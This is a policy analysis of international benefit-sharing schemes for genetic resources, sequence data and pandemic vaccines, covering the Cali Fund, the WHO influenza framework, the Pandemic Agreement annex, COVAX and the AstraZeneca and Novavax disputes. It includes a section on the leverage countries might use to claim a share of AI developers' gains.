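Governments adopted the high seas treaty, known as the BBNJ Agreement, in 2023, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers marine organisms from waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, and the sequence data that scientists derive from them. Nobody owns these waters, so there is no provider country to sign a contract with. The treaty instead requires users to share monetary benefits through a common fund. Its members decide how, for example through milestone payments or a percentage of sales, and can do so by a three-quarters majority if they can't reach consensus. Until they decide, each developed country that has joined must pay the fund an annual sum equal to half its assessed contribution to the treaty's budget, on top of that contribution. These payments don't depend on anyone finding a product, but they come from taxpayers and won't rise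 if a company profits from a marine enzyme.

### Pooling and the tracing problem

Pooling payments doesn't by itself remove the need to trace genetic material, and it leaves the incentive to pay unsolved. The plant treaty pools the money but still charges variety by variety, so somebody has to know which varieties contain material from the shared system. The Cali Fund avoids this tracing by basing its charge on a company's total revenue or profit. It is enough to know that the company is large, belongs to a listed sector and uses sequence data at all. Von Kries compares the rule to "comply or explain". A company that meets the criteria should pay unless it can show that it doesn't use such data.

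This advantage may not last. Many companies would rather pay only on the products that use sequence data, which sounds fairer. If such products brought in $50 million of the cosmetics company's $1 billion in sales, its contribution would fall from $1 million to $50,000. But someone would then have to establish which products used which data, and the company would know far more about this than anyone checking. The decision doesn't settle which basis applies. In Yerevan, the COP17 Presidency asked ministers in a letter, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, whether companies should have the choice, and the president's draft called for a study of charges on products and services.

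Another gap is that the fund covers only publicly available data, so sequences in a company's private database fall outside it. A company that relied entirely on private data would have grounds for not paying, and its claim to have used only such data would be hard to disprove.

Tracing also matters when the fund divides its money. The three criteria for allocation are biodiversity, geographic origin and countries' need for help in building capacity. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, a study of what the fund could raise and who would receive it, finds that these criteria would lead to different allocations. The records of origin are often incomplete. The president's draft avoided this difficulty by leaving origin out of its interim formula. Of the half that goes to developing and transition countries, it would distribute 70% by an index of biodiversity, 20% equally and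 10% by income. A country would therefore get no more money if one of its microbes led to a billion-dollar drug. This is a loss for countries that saw the Convention as a way to profit from their own resources, though the record of the Nagoya contracts suggests that most would be giving up very little.

### Why would a company pay?

The second half of the claim is right, because the Cali Fund has no penalty for not paying. The cosmetics company saves $1 million a year by not contributing, and it can still download sequences for free. A seed bank can refuse to send a sample to a breeder who won't accept the contract, but the fund has nothing it can withhold from a company that doesn't pay.

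Concern for reputation doesn't put much pressure on companies to pay either. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told reporters that a company may ask "why it should contribute when its competitors are not doing so". Pooling probably weakens this pressure further, because no single country or community can accuse a company of failing to pay it, as the San could over hoodia.

National law can make the rate compulsory. The decision allows this, and von Kries expects that states may introduce their own payment duties. A charge on revenue would also be fairly easy to enforce, since large companies report their sales to tax authorities and often to shareholders. If the authorities catch 90% of those who don't pay, a total penalty of about 1.1 times the debt is enough to make paying worthwhile.

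India offers some evidence that compulsory payment works. Guidelines from 2014 set charges of 0.1% to 0.5% of sales for companies that make products from the country's biological resources. In 2018 a state high court rejected the Indian firm Divya Pharmacy's argument that only foreign companies had to pay. India's $34.6 million is about two-thirds of all the money reported under the Nagoya Protocol. That total includes other kinds of payment, and India can control access to a plant in a way that is impossible with a public database, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between $34.6 million and $7,085.

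| Scheme | Charge | Who must pay? | Simplest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant treaty | 0.77% of sales of a variety | Companies that restrict further breeding | Use breeders' rights instead of a patent |
| Cali Fund | 0.1% of revenue or 1% of profit | Nobody | Don't contribute |
| High-seas treaty (interim) | Half a country's assessed contribution | Developed countries that have joined | Stay out of the treaty |
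| India's 2014 guidelines | 0.1% to 0.5% of sales | Companies using India's biological resources | Find the resource elsewhere |

So far no government is using this power for the Cali Fund. Pakhi Das, a policy adviser at the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet, said in October 2026 that no country had a law to encourage contributions and that none was discussing one. The governments of countries where large drug and biotechnology companies are based are best placed to act, but they also have the most reason to worry about burdening their own firms.

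A government could reduce this worry by charging all companies on their sales in its territory, wherever they are based. If the cosmetics company made a fifth of its sales in the European Union, an EU levy at the Cali rate would cost it $200,000, and its American and Japanese competitors would pay on the same terms. A government with a large market could therefore raise substantial sums without waiting for others. The levy would need to apply to total sales there, because companies could avoid one limited to products that use public sequence data, much as breeders avoided payments under the plant treaty.

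## Virus samples for vaccines: the influenza framework and the Pandemic Agreement

The Cali Fund has nothing to withhold from a company that doesn't pay, but in 2007 Indonesia had samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus that scientists badly wanted, because more people had caught H5N1 and died of it there than anywhere else. Indonesia refused to share the samples without a legally binding agreement on what it would get in return, according to *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders*.

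Influenza viruses change constantly, and researchers need fresh samples to judge how dangerous they have become and to design vaccines. Since the 1950s, laboratories had exchanged viruses informally through a network that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. *Arguments Against the Inequitable Distribution of Vaccines* (Eccleston-Turner and Rourke, 2021) describes Indonesia's objection that it had to give its viruses away but had no fair access to the vaccines that companies developed from them. Indonesia argued that the Convention on Biological Diversity gave it the same rights over a virus as over a plant. No state had previously used the Convention this way for a human pathogen in an international forum.

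The negotiations that followed lasted until 2011. In 2009 they stalled over the contract that accompanies a sample. Poorer countries wanted it to specify the benefits owed and to cover patents on the resulting products, and richer countries wanted neither. Under the eventual compromise, the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, contracts with companies specify benefits but generally leave the companies free to seek patents.

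### Contracts signed before a pandemic

The framework covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal ones. Countries send samples to the WHO's network, and a company outside the network that wants one signs a contract with the WHO. If a pandemic comes, the WHO collects the doses that companies owe under these contracts and distributes them according to need, regardless of which country supplied the virus. Until then, the doses are only promised, and *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* describes them as a virtual stockpile.

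A vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine production, reserve at least 10% for the WHO to buy at an affordable price, donate or reserve antiviral drugs, or license its technology to makers in developing countries. The percentages are negotiable, from about 5% to 20%. Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, found that many makers have settled on donating 8% and reserving 2%, which totals 10% of their output rather than the 20% they would commit at 10% each.

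These percentages apply to "real time" production, so the WHO receives its share as doses leave the factory. A maker that produces 10 million doses a week would owe the WHO 800,000 free doses and 200,000 at an affordable price every week. If it instead owed 10% of the year's output, it could serve richer customers first and deliver all 52 million doses it owed in December.

According to the WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, more than 100 contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, as well as up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Most of the contracts, however, are with universities and research institutes, which don't have to offer anything. Of 76 such institutions, 29 have offered a benefit anyway, usually training, according to the WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*.

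Even full delivery would protect only a small share of the world's people. If manufacturers worldwide produced 4 billion doses in the first year and each person needed two, 11% of the doses would protect 220 million people, fewer than live in Indonesia.

No company has had to deliver a dose of pandemic vaccine under these contracts. The last influenza pandemic began in 2009, two years before the framework existed, and a coronavirus, not an influenza virus, caused Covid-19. The 11% is therefore an estimate of what companies would owe, and nobody knows how much they would deliver.

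The contracts give some cause for doubt. Many have confidential "term sheets". Morich and colleagues also cite an analysis by the legal scholar Michelle Rourke that found broad force majeure clauses in contracts with manufacturers. Such clauses excuse a party when an extraordinary event prevents it from performing. Some count pandemic influenza as such an event, so the pandemic that triggers a company's duty to deliver could also excuse the company from it.

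The WHO is a party to every contract and so has standing to enforce it, whereas the San had no claim against Pfizer. Some contracts provide for arbitration, while others put non-binding conciliation first. Morich and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect the WHO to routinely sue or start arbitration against companies that have far more resources. Delay may be a worse problem, because people need a pandemic vaccine within months and damages awarded two years later would come too late.

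The WHO will also compete with other buyers. The European Commission has reserved capacity to make up to 325 million vaccines a year in a future emergency, according to Zawya's *EU secures vaccine deals with Pfizer and others for future pandemic*. A maker with enough output could honour its contracts with both the WHO and the Commission, but in the first weeks it might have to decide whom to supply late. The government of the country where the factory is located could also ban exports, and a company's contract with the WHO doesn't bind that government.

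### Yearly payments by industry

The framework's other instrument is a fund with a good record of collecting money. Companies that make influenza vaccines, drugs or diagnostic tests and use the WHO's network pay into it every year, as the WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains. The money pays for helping countries prepare for a pandemic, responding to one, and running the framework. Since 2012 the WHO has collected $355 million, 97% of what it expected, according to Morich and colleagues. That is nearly seven times what countries have reported receiving under the Nagoya Protocol, and about 50,000 times what the Cali Fund has raised.

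A likely reason is that these companies deal with the network year after year. They sell seasonal vaccines in a market worth about $9 billion a year and have to keep updating them as the viruses change. The WHO divides a fairly stable total among them according to their seasonal sales, so nobody has to trace a virus to a product or wait for a pandemic. The total was about $28 million a year at first and $33.7 million from 2025.

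The payments are also small, at less than 0.4% of the market, so a company that refused to pay would save little and risk its relations with a network it relies on. But the total doesn't grow with the companies' gains. If a company made a fortune from a pandemic, its contribution might barely change, because the formula is based on seasonal sales.

This model is hard to copy for other diseases. Morich and colleagues point out that most companies working on potential pandemic pathogens are small or medium-sized, rely on public funding and may have no sales. They suggest charging for access to samples and data, and expect that governments will have to pay much of the cost at first.

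### The Pandemic Agreement's 20%

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the COVID-19 pandemic, in which rich countries bought up much of the early vaccine supply. Article 12 extends the exchange of samples for doses beyond influenza. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer is to give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests for the disease. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices.

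| | Influenza framework | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Influenza viruses with pandemic potential | Any pathogen with pandemic potential, perhaps excluding influenza |
| Share donated | Usually 8% of vaccine output | At least 10% of output |
| Share reserved at affordable prices | Usually 2% | The rest of the 20% target |
| Does using sequence data create a duty? | No | Yes, on terms still under negotiation |
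| Yearly payments by industry | $33.7 million | Undecided |
| In force? | Since 2011 | No |

The Independent Panel's *Regional Self Reliance Pandemic Readiness* (2025), from the experts who reviewed the world's response to Covid-19, lists the 20% target among provisions that could help regions become more self-reliant. But only the 10% donation is a firm minimum, and only companies that sign a contract owe anything. A company will sign if it wants something it can't get otherwise, which is why governments are still arguing about access to samples and data.

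Governments have to settle that argument in an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and the agreement won't open for signature until they do. The first draft of the annex grew from seven pages to 37 as delegations put back wording they wanted. Governments missed their deadline of May 2026 for finishing it and gave themselves another year.

### Who must sign, and when do they owe doses?

In December 2025 more than 80 states, mainly African countries and members of the Group for Equity, proposed complete standard contracts for the annex. The Group for Equity is an alliance of mostly developing countries that includes Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. The European Union and other industrialised countries objected to imposing full conditions on every user from the earliest stage of research. They argued that this would slow the research, burden small companies and encourage users to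 bypass the system. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) sets out both positions.

*Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU opposes the contracts developing countries want, and that its chief negotiator has criticised these countries' "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that it was normal to want to know what each side had committed to. But Buder reports that the EU's own proposal also includes binding contracts, so the disagreement seems to be about whether the annex should contain the full terms, or only minimum requirements that leave the WHO to negotiate the rest with each company.

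The influenza contracts are a good reason to write at least the escape clauses into the annex. A company can most easily get a generous force majeure clause when it negotiates privately with an organisation that is anxious for it to sign. The WHO's model influenza contract left the parties to agree on liability, dispute settlement and much else. Morich and colleagues recommend standard terms on these points, a rule that a pandemic never counts as force majeure, and flexibility over which benefits each company provides.

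Governments also disagree about where the data should be kept. Under the African countries' "federated" model, samples and sequences would stay with countries or regional bodies, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting access. The EU's "hybrid" model would build on existing laboratories and databases, with different levels of access. Both would give each sample a permanent identifier linked to its sequences. An identifier can show where a sequence came from, but it can't stop a company that has already downloaded the sequence from using it without signing a contract.

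Another dispute is over what should trigger companies' obligations. Article 12's percentages apply only when the WHO has declared a pandemic emergency, its highest level of alert. An Ebola outbreak can kill thousands of people in a few poor countries without reaching that level. The annex therefore has to set out what companies must provide in a "public health emergency of international concern", the level below. According to *PABS IGWG7 Debriefing of Informals* (2026), delegates in July 2026 supported a minimum share of real-time production for these emergencies, but there was little support for a single fixed quantity. They wanted flexibility because needs and manufacturers' capacity vary.

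That is a fair reason, but a minimum that each company negotiates for itself could be very low. Waiting for any declaration also makes containment less likely, because doses are most likely to contain an outbreak before it has spread far enough to justify one.

According to the same debriefing, delegations were beginning to agree on a compulsory fee for access. They disagreed about whether companies should also have to pay a percentage of their revenue or whether that should be one option on a list. A fee would bring in money between pandemics but wouldn't rise if a product became very profitable.

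By autumn the talks were calm but slow. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the September round produced no consensus, though delegations noted some convergence. Governments were still discussing how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential and whether to leave influenza to the existing framework. The next round ended in mid-November with the annex unfinished. Governments still aim to have it ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026).

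### Can samples buy fair access?

Eccleston-Turner and Rourke argue that trading samples for vaccines can't produce fair results, even through the WHO. Companies want to give as little as possible, while countries want to get as much as possible. In a pandemic the companies have the stronger position, because vaccines have few sellers and many desperate buyers. A company that dislikes the WHO's terms can sell to someone else, but a country that can't get vaccines may lose many of its people.

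The WHO also can't reward a country for sharing samples, because it has to send doses where people need them most. A country that withholds its samples therefore has the same claim to doses as one that shares them. Rewarding sharing with doses would give countries a stronger incentive to share, but it would divert vaccines from the people who need them most. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke also object in principle, because they regard access to medicine as a human right that shouldn't depend on whether a government has a virus to trade.

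Their most damaging point is that a sample loses its bargaining value once the virus spreads abroad. In 2015 researchers wanted samples of the Zika virus from Brazil, where doctors had linked it to birth defects. Brazil's access law made it unclear when scientists could export samples, and European and American researchers worked mostly with viruses from earlier outbreaks. While lawyers for Brazil and the United States negotiated, Zika reached Puerto Rico, a US territory, and American scientists no longer needed Brazil's permission to study a current outbreak.

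Even if a country keeps its virus samples, sequence data can make them unnecessary, as it can with plant samples. The influenza framework requires countries to share sequences quickly but doesn't oblige those who use them to give anything back. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke warn that governments may still prepare for a pandemic expecting doses that never come. They would separate the two aims by sharing samples openly and getting medicines to everyone through an independent system.

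Poorer countries can reply that the world has already tried open sharing. Laboratories exchanged influenza viruses freely for half a century, and companies owed nothing in return until Indonesia refused to keep sharing. In November 2026, Pakistan, speaking for countries of the eastern Mediterranean region, also disputed that public sequences make cooperation unnecessary. It said that finding data somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). At the same meeting, Indonesia said that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

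Industry's alternative looks like charity. IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, has endorsed a declaration that pledges to reserve "an allocation" of real-time production for people in lower-income countries. Because the declaration doesn't specify the amount, a company could keep that promise with 10% of its output or with 0.1%.

The critics are probably right about a single sample in the middle of an outbreak, but the influenza framework came out of somewhat different circumstances. Indonesia's refusal threatened a network that companies and rich countries expected to use for years, and it came before a pandemic, when there was time to negotiate. The critics also need to explain who would pay for an independent system and why. If poorer countries share everything first, they have to rely on the goodwill of governments that will be trying to get vaccines for their own voters.

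Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, proposes that governments instead require companies to share benefits as a condition of authorising and selling their pandemic products. Nobody would then need to prove which sample or sequence a company had used, and scientists could exchange data freely.

This solves the tracing problem, but a country can't credibly threaten to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic. The condition would work better if governments with large markets adopted it in advance and backed it with fines or restrictions on the company's other products. Most of those governments are rich, so poorer countries would again depend on rich governments' willingness to act.

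Poorer countries also weaken their position when they bargain separately. By January 2026 the United States had signed 15 agreements with developing countries that exchange aid and commercial deals for samples and outbreak data. Each government may have gained from its deal, but if American companies can get samples and data this way, they have less reason to sign a contract that supplies everyone else.

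### What AI developers need from other countries

Countries that want a share of the gains from AI could also look for something that developers need. The lesson from influenza is that whatever they choose should be hard to copy or replace, and that developers should still need it after they have succeeded.

Of the things a country could withhold from AI developers, data most resembles a virus sample, but it probably gives the country the least leverage. Developers have already copied much of the public internet, and a country can't take its part back. It can withhold new data, such as hospital records or recordings of a language that few people speak online, but a developer can often buy similar data elsewhere or do without it. Such data may be worth an upfront fee, but it is unlikely to support a claim to a share of all the developer's future profits.

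Minerals are harder to copy, but the countries that control them are mostly not the poorest. China, itself a leading AI power, dominates production of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and restricted gallium exports in 2023. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which goes mainly into batteries. An embargo might delay data centre construction for a while, but buyers would run down their stocks, look for substitutes and open mines elsewhere, and their installed chips would keep working.

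Energy gives a stronger position to the few countries with a lot to spare. Before construction, a developer can play possible hosts off against each other. Once it has spent billions on a site, the host can demand more, up to roughly what it would cost the developer to leave. This reverses the usual commitment problem, because the host is tempted to break its word. Developers will anticipate this and prefer governments they trust, or ask for legal protection before they build. A host could avoid the problem by asking for shares in the developer from the start, although it would have little reason to pass them on to countries without data centres.

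Most countries' strongest leverage over AI developers is access to customers. Developers need that access every year, and a charge on sales rises as they sell more, without anyone having to trace whose data went into a model. Large AI developers already have substantial sales, unlike most companies that work on unfamiliar viruses. Governments could therefore start by collecting modest yearly payments, as the influenza framework did, instead of waiting for a windfall.

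A country can't extract more from a developer than access to its market is worth to that developer. Suppose a developer makes $100 billion in profit worldwide, of which $50 million comes from one small country. If that country demands $60 million as the price of staying, the developer is better off leaving. By itself, the country can claim at most 0.05% of the developer's profit. A group of countries that together account for 20% of the profit could in theory claim up to $20 billion, but only if none of them made a separate deal.

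Even a large group would hurt its own businesses by shutting out the best AI, so developers might not believe the threat, just as vaccine makers might not. Access to customers would also matter less to a developer that earned most of its money by using its AI rather than selling access to it, for example to design drugs or trade shares.

A country's consent to AI rules could become more valuable. The governments of leading AI countries may want others to adopt safety standards, protect models from theft and refuse to host developers who are trying to escape regulation. A country can withdraw this cooperation if the money stops, but it can't take back data it has already handed over. How much its consent is worth depends on whether the rules can work without it. As long as a few companies and countries control the advanced chips, a poor country with no data centres gives up very little by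 promising not to train dangerous models. If such models become cheap enough to build almost anywhere, the leading governments will need nearly every country's agreement, and even a small country could ask for something in return. But that country would be bargaining with a government, which would still have to make its own companies pay.

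## COVAX and the Covid-19 vaccine contracts

The influenza contracts remain untested, but in 2021 vaccine makers had to deliver under their Covid-19 contracts. The most ambitious contracts were with COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines jointly for most of the world and share them out by population. The WHO launched it in April 2020 with Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research.

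### Joint buying and equal shares

More than 190 countries and territories joined COVAX. Richer ones paid for their own doses, and donors paid for the doses of 92 lower-income ones. Gavi combined the orders and signed advance purchase agreements, in which a buyer commits to take a number of doses before regulators approve the vaccine. A manufacturer with a guaranteed buyer can afford to build a factory earlier. Participating countries would have a claim on a range of candidate vaccines, so one failed trial wouldn't leave them with nothing.

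COVAX planned to offer every country enough vaccine for 20% of its people before any country got more. At two doses per person, a country of 10 million would receive 4 million doses, whether it was rich or poor.

Under the scheme, a government could join COVAX and also buy vaccines for itself. In an independent evaluation for Gavi's board, *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023) found that COVAX's designers expected rich countries to do this, but not on such a scale or so aggressively.

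### Half the doses, and most of them late

| | Target for 2021 | Delivered by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 2 billion | 957 million |
| The 92 lower-income participants | 950 million | 833 million |
| Countries paying for themselves | 950 million | About 110 million |

The lower-income countries received 88% of their target, but deliveries were small and sporadic for the first six months, and most doses came at the end of the year. By the middle of 2021, only about 1% of people in low-income countries had received a first dose, compared with about half in high-income countries. By the end of December, the figures were 9% and roughly three-quarters.

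COVAX was slow to account for the problem in its own forecasts. In June 2021 it still expected to reach 2 billion doses by January 2022, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Gavi Board strengthens commitment to reaching the most vulnerable through routine immunisation* (2021). Health ministries that planned campaigns around such forecasts had nurses and refrigerators ready at the wrong time.

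### Why the doses came late

The first cause was that rich countries bought vaccines before COVAX could. In August 2020 COVAX had one supply contract, with the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. By then the United States had deals with at least six developers that entitled it to 800 million doses, more than two for every American. Britain ordered more than five doses per person. At the end of 2020, COVAX had binding contracts for 370 million doses, less than a fifth of its target for 2021.

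COVAX also paid less. Cooper and colleagues estimate that it paid $6.75 per dose of Pfizer's vaccine, while high-income countries paid an average of $20.85. Low prices were one of COVAX's successes, but during a shortage they gave manufacturers a reason to fill its orders last.

A second cause, shortage of cash, is harder to assess. By December 2020 donors had pledged $2.4 billion for the lower-income countries but had paid in only $400 million, enough for about 130 million doses at the Serum Institute's price of $3. Gavi's rules required it to have the money before making a binding commitment, and its audit and finance committee at first refused to let it cover the gap with its core funds. Some insiders told the evaluators that this delayed deals. Others said no finished deal waited for cash, and the large contracts with Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson came months after the money arrived.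 Lack of cash probably weakened COVAX's position in 2020 but doesn't explain most of the delay in 2021.

The third cause was India's halt to vaccine exports in April 2021, during a deadly second wave. COVAX had expected 64% of its doses in the first five months of the year to come from the Serum Institute of India, including more than 110 million before May. It planned to eventually buy more than a billion doses from the company. That is about the size of COVAX's shortfall in 2021, though not all of those doses were due that year.

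Gavi had paid the Serum Institute $300 million in advance, with the Gates Foundation carrying the risk, to build production capacity for lower-income countries. The Indian government was not a party to that contract and could stop the doses at the border. India had a stronger excuse than most, since it was one of the 92 lower-income participants and its people were dying in large numbers. It later administered more than 1.5 billion doses of the Serum Institute's vaccines. The capacity Gavi had paid for did protect people in a poorer country, but few of those doses reached Africa until late in the year.

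Other governments interfered with exports. In March 2021, Italy used new European Union rules to block 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. Many people in the industry believed that American restrictions were holding back ingredients that vaccine makers elsewhere needed.

RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) attributes the shortage before 2022 primarily to COVAX's heavy dependence on a single source, the Serum Institute. Cooper and colleagues put more weight on competition from rich countries. The two explanations are compatible, because COVAX depended on the Serum Institute partly because other buyers had already claimed much of the remaining manufacturers' capacity. It isn't clear that any other company could have supplied as much in the first half of 2021.

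The fourth cause was the contracts. Most of COVAX's agreements gave indicative delivery schedules but no enforceable dates, so a manufacturer could fall behind without breaking its agreement. No company has admitted to putting COVAX at the back of the queue, though many of the evaluators' interviewees believed that some had. Outsiders couldn't check, because the companies didn't publish their delivery queues. Gavi's managers said that, because of non-disclosure agreements, they could say little publicly about particular companies.

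Donations eventually filled much of the gap and made up about half of COVAX's supply in 2021. The largest source was a US deal with Pfizer for 500 million doses, later doubled to a billion, some of which COVAX paid for. Other governments gave away doses they had ordered and no longer needed, sometimes close to their expiry date. By the end of the year, donors had committed more than 900 million doses and COVAX had shipped 470 million of them. The donations were very useful, but their timing depended on when the donors had enough for themselves.

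### AstraZeneca: what best reasonable efforts were worth

The European Union was a much stronger buyer than COVAX, but it too had trouble enforcing a delivery schedule. It had ordered 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine for delivery by the end of June 2021. In January the company announced that it couldn't meet the contract's delivery numbers, according to the European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021). By the end of March, it had delivered only about 30 million of the 120 million doses due.

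AstraZeneca replied that the schedule was an estimate. It had promised only to use its "Best Reasonable Efforts" to make and deliver the doses, which the contract defined as the efforts that a company of similar size and resources would make, given the urgent need to end a pandemic. Under Belgian law, which governed the contract, a supplier that promises a result and fails to deliver it must normally show an excuse such as force majeure. If the supplier promised only its efforts, the buyer has to prove that the supplier didn't try hard enough.

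The Commission and the member states sued AstraZeneca in Brussels, and on 18 June the court granted interim measures. EU Reporter's *Belgian court finds AstraZeneca should have used UK production* explains that the court found the company had not made its best reasonable efforts, because it had reserved production at Oxford for Britain even though the EU's contract also listed that site. AstraZeneca had agreed to give Britain priority but had assured the EU that it had no conflicting obligations, and the court called its conduct a serious breach.

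The remedy was much weaker than the EU had requested. The court ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses in three instalments between 26 July and 27 September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose, according to WiredGov's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021). DW reported that the EU had asked for €10 per dose per day, which would have cost the company €300 for a dose that arrived 30 days late.

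| | Doses |
|---|---|
| Contract schedule to the end of June 2021 | 300 million |
| EU's request to the court, to the end of September | 300 million |
| Court's order, to 27 September, including earlier deliveries | 80.2 million |
| Delivered by the date of the order | More than 70 million |
| Delivered by the end of June | 99.5 million |

The court had set the required quantity so low that AstraZeneca met the order about four weeks before the first instalment was due and paid no penalty. The possible penalty of up to €500 million, several times the price of the doses, therefore had no effect. American Pharmaceutical Review's *AstraZeneca Welcomes Court Ruling on Supply of COVID-19 Vaccine to Europe* reports the company's view that the court had also denied the EU any right of priority over other customers.

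The finding of serious breach may still have helped the EU negotiate. In September 2021 the two sides settled, and AstraZeneca made a "firm commitment" to deliver the remaining 200 million doses by the end of March 2022, nine months after the original date. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers* sets out the rebates for delay, which started at 10% of a dose's price after one month and reached 40% after three. To avoid a rebate, the company had to prove that the delay was beyond its control. This reversal of the burden of proof was probably the EU's most useful gain, but the rebates were small. On a dose costing €3, the largest would be €1.20, about an eighth of the court's penalty.

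Drafters could weaken an efforts clause further. The EU's contract with CureVac, a German company whose vaccine never reached the market, listed commitments to other purchasers among the reasons that could excuse a delay. A company with such a clause can sell the same output twice and use the first sale to excuse its failure to deliver on the second. The public also struggled to find out what governments had accepted. The Commission blacked out definitions of "best reasonable efforts" when it released its vaccine purchase agreements, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2024 that the Commission hadn't shown how disclosure would harm the companies, according to JURIST's *EU court orders increased transparency in COVID-19 vaccine contracts* (2024).

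### Novavax: recovering a prepayment

Gavi's dispute with the American company Novavax was over money Gavi had prepaid for Novavax's vaccine. In May 2021 Gavi agreed to buy 350 million doses for COVAX and prepaid about $700 million. The WHO didn't authorise the vaccine until December, and within months COVAX had more doses than countries wanted. Novavax ended the contract in late 2022. According to BioPharma Dive, Novavax said that Gavi had failed to order the doses and that the payments were non-refundable, while Gavi accused Novavax of breaking the agreement. The case went to arbitration, and they settled in February 2024 before the arbitrators ruled.

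The settlement could be worth $700 million, the full amount of the prepayments, but only part of that is certain to reach Gavi. Gavi (2024) lists three parts:

- Novavax paid $75 million at once.
- It owes $80 million a year until the end of 2028, or $400 million in all. Gavi can take this in vaccines for poorer countries instead of cash.
- It gives Gavi up to $225 million in further credit, which Gavi can use only if it wants still more of Novavax's vaccines.

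If poorer countries don't want those extra vaccines, the settlement is worth $475 million, or 68% of the prepayments. The payments are spread over five years, and discounted at 8% a year they are worth about $394 million, or 56%. At the end of 2025 Novavax still owed $275 million of the $400 million, so Gavi had recovered about $200 million in cash or vaccines.

Gavi might have won more in arbitration, or nothing. But a large award could have bankrupted Novavax, leaving it unable to pay in full. As security, Gavi obtained a claim on money that the Serum Institute owes Novavax under a malaria vaccine agreement, which Gavi can pursue if Novavax defaults.

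An independent escrow agent could have protected the $700 million better by holding it until the doses were ready. But companies want prepayments to fund trials and factories, and they can't spend money held in escrow. A buyer that wants to speed up production has to accept some of the risk or take security from the beginning.

### Doses and know-how

COVAX gave countries finished doses and left the technology with the companies. A company can stop supplying doses, but it can't easily take back its knowledge once it has taught another manufacturer to make the vaccine.

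In April 2020 Oxford University said that by default it would offer non-exclusive, royalty-free licences for its Covid-19 inventions during the pandemic. Within weeks, however, it agreed to license its vaccine exclusively to AstraZeneca. Nobody outside the university could hold it to its earlier statement, because a default was all it had announced, not a commitment.

Under the exclusive licence, AstraZeneca had to supply poorer countries and undertook to make no profit during the pandemic. But it largely decided for itself when the pandemic was over. In November 2021 it announced that it would take a modest profit on new orders, though it would still supply low-income countries at no profit. The WHO didn't end its Covid-19 emergency until May 2023. A trigger that outsiders controlled, such as the WHO's declaration that the emergency was over, would have kept the no-profit terms in force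 for another year and a half.

AstraZeneca also passed its technology to other makers, including the Serum Institute. It is hard to say whether open licences would have produced more vaccine, because a vaccine maker usually needs the originator's cells, methods and help from its staff to start production, as well as a licence. By contrast, a competent chemist can often copy an ordinary drug from its patent.

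In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend intellectual property rules for Covid-19 products. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, but other rich countries resisted, and the WTO didn't reach a decision until June 2022. For five years, the decision made it easier for developing countries to authorise production of patented Covid-19 vaccines and to export them. It didn't oblige any company to teach others how to make the vaccines, which limited what it could achieve, and by then the world had a surplus.

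The American company Moderna had already given would-be copiers something similar. In October 2020 it pledged not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but no other company brought a copy of its vaccine to market. Moderna had made the pledge on its own, and in March 2022 it limited the pledge to the 92 lower-income countries, again on its own. That August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech for infringement.

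Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech declined to share their methods for making vaccines from messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for cells to make a viral protein. So Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, set out to reproduce Moderna's vaccine from public information as part of a WHO-backed programme. It had made laboratory quantities by early 2022, less than a year after the programme began, and the WHO arranged for it to train about 15 manufacturers in other developing countries. But making a few laboratory batches is much easier than running trials and producing millions of consistent doses. The programme didn't supply a vaccine during the emergency and has since turned towards other diseases, though it may be useful in the next pandemic.

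Brazil did much better with the companies' cooperation. In 2020, two of its public institutes made agreements, one with AstraZeneca and the other with the Chinese company Sinovac. The institute working with AstraZeneca began by filling vials with imported vaccine and later learned to make the active ingredient. Brazil got 55% of its doses through these agreements by the end of 2021 and only 3% from COVAX. But the AstraZeneca transfer cost the Brazilian government around $350 million, and both institutes already had experienced staff and working factories, while most low-income countries had neither.

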